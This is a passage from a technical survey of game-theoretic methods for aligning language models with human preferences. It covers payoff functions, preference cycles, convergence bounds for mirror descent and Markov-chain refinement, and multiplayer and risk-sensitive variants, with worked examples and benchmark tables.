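Reward-based training does worse in this analysis. Without a KL limit, its distortion is at least about s for large s, twice that of the equilibrium. With a limit, it can grow exponentially in s. In the example that proves this, most comparisons involve a response c that the reference policy almost never gives. The scores of two other responses, a and b, then depend mainly on how each does against c, and a tiny minority that loves b can lift it above a, although a has a much higher average utility. The KL limit prevents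 the policy from moving to c, so the policy settles on b. The example requires comparison data that differ greatly from the reference policy's responses, and Gölz and colleagues do not know whether distortion can grow exponentially when the two match.

The equilibrium can still lose a factor of s/2 because it depends only on how often each response wins each comparison. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) gives an example with three models that train on their own preferences while observing one another. One model, with a quarter of the total influence, scores y₀ six points above y₁. The others score y₁ one point above y₀. Weighted by influence, the scores favour y₀ by 1.5 to 0.75. In a comparison, however, a six-point lead counts for no more than a certain win. With the same weights, the first model adds 0.25 × 0.5 ≈ 0.13 for y₀ and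 the others add 0.75 × 0.23 ≈ 0.17 for y₁, so y₁ wins.

An ordinary reward model would not necessarily fix this. If all pairs appear equally often and each model's comparisons are weighted by its influence, the fitted scores also rank y₁ first. The strength of the minority's preference counts in full only if developers fit each group's scores separately and then put them on a common scale, and choosing that scale is both an ethical and a technical question.

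### Changing the payoff

In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace the win rate P(y ≻ y′) as the payoff with Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)), for an arbitrary function Ψ, and work out which properties still hold. Their results assume that no two responses tie, which excludes exact paraphrases, and the results in the last two rows also assume that Ψ is continuous at 1/2.

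| Property of the solution | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| If one response beats all others, the policy always gives it | Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2, and Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t > 1/2 |
| The same, and the policy randomises if no response beats all others | Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for all t |
| The policy uses only responses from the Smith set | Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t |

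The *Smith set* is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. The equality in the last row makes the game symmetric between the players.

These conditions are easy to meet. Shi and colleagues point out that a learned preference model is a distorted version of the true preferences. It can be badly calibrated and still lead to the response that beats all others, as long as it gets the direction of every majority right. The Smith-set property is more fragile because it requires P̂(y ≻ y′) + P̂(y′ ≻ y) to equal one. Several preference models in use, including the one Munos and colleagues trained, do not guarantee this.

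The log-odds, Ψ(t) = log(t/(1−t)), meet all the conditions. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, this payoff is the difference between the two responses' scores, and the game has the same solution as maximising the reward. But when preferences form a cycle, different payoffs lead to different mixtures. In the three-response game that Liu and colleagues built for COMAL, the second response gets 27% of the probability if the payoff is the win rate, 24% if it is the log-odds, and 33% if every win counts the same regardless of margin. The properties in the table give no reason to prefer any one of these payoffs.

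None of them reproduces the population's preference shares either. If 60% of people prefer A to B, every payoff that meets the table's conditions leads to a policy that always gives A. Shi and colleagues prove that, in general, no smooth and learnable Ψ can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches the preference shares, even if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

A KL penalty does not solve the problem, because no single τ makes the policy match every preference split. With two responses and a uniform reference policy, the regularised equilibrium matches a 60–40 split when τ is about 0.25, but an 80–20 split when τ is about 0.22. Matching may not be desirable anyway, since if a fifth of people prefer a false answer, a policy that matches their share gives that answer a fifth of the time.

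### How often real preferences form cycles

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, when no two responses tie, some scoring of the responses agrees with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. The game may still be needed even if cycles are rare, because standard training does not always find such a scoring. In the colour example, blue beats red, red beats green and blue beats green, so there is no cycle, yet the fitted scores put red first.

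No published study seems to have measured how often the majority preferences of human annotators form cycles over a language model's responses. Measuring this would be expensive, because distinguishing a 55% majority from a tie with a standard error of 2.5 points takes 400 judgments per pair, or 1,200 for the three pairs among three responses. Most preference datasets have only one or a few judgments per pair.

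The available evidence is indirect. Hosseini and colleagues found no overall winner in 26% of their sets of 64 responses, but a preference model made those judgments. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built four datasets of 216 to 363 cyclic examples from UltraFeedback, which rates responses on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The cycles come from switching the criterion between comparisons, for example by judging one pair on honesty and the next on helpfulness. These datasets show that a preference model may need to represent cycles, but they don't measure how often cycles occur.

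*Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models by majority vote over three measures at a time, such as accuracy, running time and output length. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of the MMLU knowledge test. The search made cycles easier to find because it covered every combination of three measures from a list of six and needed only one cycle per subject. The votes also came from performance measures rather than people.

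*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) studied how language models choose between pairs of items. It explains cycles in these choices as the result of mixing several orderings, each consistent on its own, just as a majority vote can be cyclic even when each annotator is consistent. This matters for the many experiments in which a language model supplies the preferences.

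### One number for speed and distance

Koriyama and Liang, writing in June 2026, measure how far a preference game is from a reward problem. Let c be the smallest number for which there are scores f such that P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 differs from f(y) − f(y′) by at most c for every pair. (Their own measure is c/τ, because they divide the payoffs by τ.) Write E(y, y′) for what the scores leave unexplained. The win rate of y against a policy π is then

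P(y ≻ π) = 1/2 + f(y) − (the average of f under π) + (the average of E(y, y′) over y′ from π).

The average of f under π is the same for every y, so it cancels when the policy is rescaled. The opponent affects the update only through the last term, which is never larger than c. If c is zero, the opponent has no effect and the game is an ordinary reward problem.

With three responses, c equals one third of |P(1 ≻ 2) + P(2 ≻ 3) + P(3 ≻ 1) − 3/2|.

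| Preferences | 1 beats 2 | 2 beats 3 | 1 beats 3 | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle of the three annotators | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0.167 |
| Everyone ranks them 1, 2, 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.167 |
| Blue, red, green | 60% | 100% | 60% | 0.167 |
| Bradley–Terry scores 2, 1, 0 | 73% | 73% | 88% | 0.027 |

Koriyama and Liang describe their measure, c, as capturing the non-transitive part of the preferences. When the payoffs are win rates, however, the table shows that a unanimous ranking, which is transitive, gets the same c as a cycle. This happens because win rates cannot exceed 100% and so do not add up the way score differences do. With log-odds as the payoff, c is zero whenever the Bradley–Terry model holds.

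The convergence theorem concerns a version of mirror descent in which the opponent ρₜ is the exact regularised best response to πₜ, and the next policy maximises

P(π ≻ ρₜ) − τ KL(π, μ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ).

In the notation used here, if η is at most τ/c², then

KL(π\*, πₜ) ≤ (1 + ητ)^(−t) KL(π\*, μ).

This has the same form as Wang and colleagues' result for Magnetic Preference Optimization, with c in place of their constant L. A smaller c allows longer steps because the opponent's reply changes less from one step to the next. At τ = 0.1, the three-annotator cycle allows η = 3.6, and each step cuts the error by at least 26%, compared with 17% for Nash Mirror Prox. For the Bradley–Terry scores in the table, η can be 136, and each step divides the error by almost 15. At the worst possible value, c = 1/2, each step cuts the error by 4%. For a given c, making τ ten times smaller still requires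 about a hundred times as many steps, as with ordinary mirror descent.

A developer has to know c to use the longest step. Koriyama and Liang bound it using the largest imbalance |P(x ≻ y) + P(y ≻ z) + P(z ≻ x) − 3/2| over all sets of three responses, which is between c and 3c. For text, nobody can check every set, and a developer who relies on a sample can miss the largest imbalance and choose a step that is too long. c is also rarely small when preferences are win rates. Almost any prompt has a good answer, a mediocre one and a string of gibberish that nearly everyone ranks in that order, so c is at least about 1/6 whether or not there are cycles.

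Without the penalty for leaving πₜ (an infinite η), the players take turns best-responding to each other. Koriyama and Liang prove that this converges if c is smaller than τ, with the error in total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) multiplied by (c/τ)² each round. If c is at least 1/6, τ must therefore exceed 1/6.

The same ratio, c/τ, determines how far the equilibrium can be from a reward-based solution. If each response's reward is its average win rate against μ, maximising that reward with a KL penalty gives the IPO policy. This policy is also the first step of repeated best response starting from μ. Koriyama and Liang prove that when c/τ is small, the second step removes nearly all the remaining difference from the equilibrium. They suggest that two steps may bring most of the benefit if training takes a lot of compute.

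The running example agrees at τ = 1, where c/τ is 0.17. The IPO policy is 0.0013 from the regularised equilibrium in total variation, and the second step removes more than 90% of that distance. At τ = 0.1, c/τ is 1.7 and the approximation fails. The IPO policy is 0.072 from the equilibrium, and the second step increases the distance to 0.081. The experiments in earlier sections mostly used τ of 0.01 or less, which makes c/τ larger still, so the theorem doesn't show that two steps were enough in those experiments.

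### Letting the second player see the first answer

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, by Pásztor and colleagues, uses a sequential game much like SRPO's, in which a follower sees a leader's answer and tries to improve on it. The target is a pair of policies with different roles, so the guarantees for self-play don't carry over directly, because they rely on one policy acting as both players. However, users can keep asking the follower for improvements. In experiments with models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, a follower also improved answers from other model families without further training.

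Koriyama and Liang drop the game altogether and keep only the refinement. In their *Markov chain from human feedback*, a system replaces its current answer x with a new answer y drawn with probability proportional to

μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ x)/τ).

Repeating this step leads to a unique long-run distribution over answers, which is the new target. With τ = 0.1, the target for the three annotators is (0.38, 0.29, 0.33), with a guaranteed win rate of 48.5%, against 46.8% for the regularised equilibrium. Koriyama and Liang leave open which social-choice properties the target has in general. The target matches the equilibrium to first order when c/τ is small.

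The chain converges linearly for every τ above zero and has no step size to choose. Each step multiplies the error, measured in total variation, by at most the smaller of 1 − e^(−2c/τ) and c/τ. For the three annotators, this guarantees that the error falls by at least 3.6% per step at τ = 0.1, but guarantees practically no reduction at τ = 0.01, where e^(−2c/τ) is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Koriyama and Liang illustrate the benefit with a user who keeps asking until the favourite of three responses appears. Independent draws from the uniform equilibrium take three attempts on average, while always moving to the response that beats the current one takes two. But any system that avoids repeating itself would also take two, so the example gives little evidence about using preferences to refine answers. They have not yet tried the method on a language model.

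### More players, or less risk

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, argue that a single opponent is too narrow and let each policy compete against several. In their exact update, a player starts from the geometric mean of its opponents' policies and reweights responses by their average win rate against those opponents. If all players share one preference model and start from the same policy, they stay identical, and the update reduces to plain self-play. In that case, the target is still the equilibrium of the two-player game, and the average policy has the usual guarantee of a gap of order 1/√T.

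The target changes if each player has its own preference model, for instance one for helpfulness and one for safety. The payoffs then don't add up to a constant, and the convergence guarantee no longer holds. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) studies a different game with k + 1 players. It proves that an equilibrium exists in which all players use the same policy. There may be other equilibria in which they use different policies, so the solution may not be unique, unlike in the regularised two-player game.

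The version that Wu, Huang and colleagues trained uses several past policies as opponents, with weights set by hand. They trained Gemma-2-9B for three iterations, using a reward model to supply the preferences and GPT-5-mini as the judge.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.2% | 45.0% |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% |
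| Multiplayer, past policies | 57.3% | 52.3% |
| Multiplayer, three reward models | 56.0–59.6% | 50.3–51.2% |

In the last row, each of three policies learned from a different reward model. The version without a guarantee did about as well as the version with past policies. The paper also presents a score of 3.33% on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest as a sign of superior reasoning because the two-player methods scored zero, but the difference is one correct answer out of 30.

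*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) keeps two players but changes what they maximise. A response that wins half the time against every opponent has the same average win rate as one that always beats half the opponents and always loses to the rest. A *risk measure* can favour the steadier response by giving more weight to bad outcomes. The framework can also apply such a measure across annotators, which would penalise blue for its two last places.

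The new target is the fixed point

π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(R(y, π)/τ),

where R(y, π) is the risk-adjusted win rate of y against π. Adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the risk measure, and Horwitz and colleagues use this to show that a single policy playing itself is still enough. With exact payoffs, the final policy of extragradient training also still converges linearly, with τ − 2λ in place of τ in the rate, where λ depends on the risk measure. A developer who wants to use a small τ can therefore adjust for risk only slightly before the guarantee fails.

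Sampling also introduces bias, because most risk measures have no unbiased estimate from a limited number of comparisons. Training then levels off at an error that smaller steps do not remove. Horwitz and colleagues add a second, faster process that tracks and corrects the bias, leaving only ordinary sampling noise. In their experiments, adjusting for risk improved safety win rates without a statistically significant drop in preference win rates.
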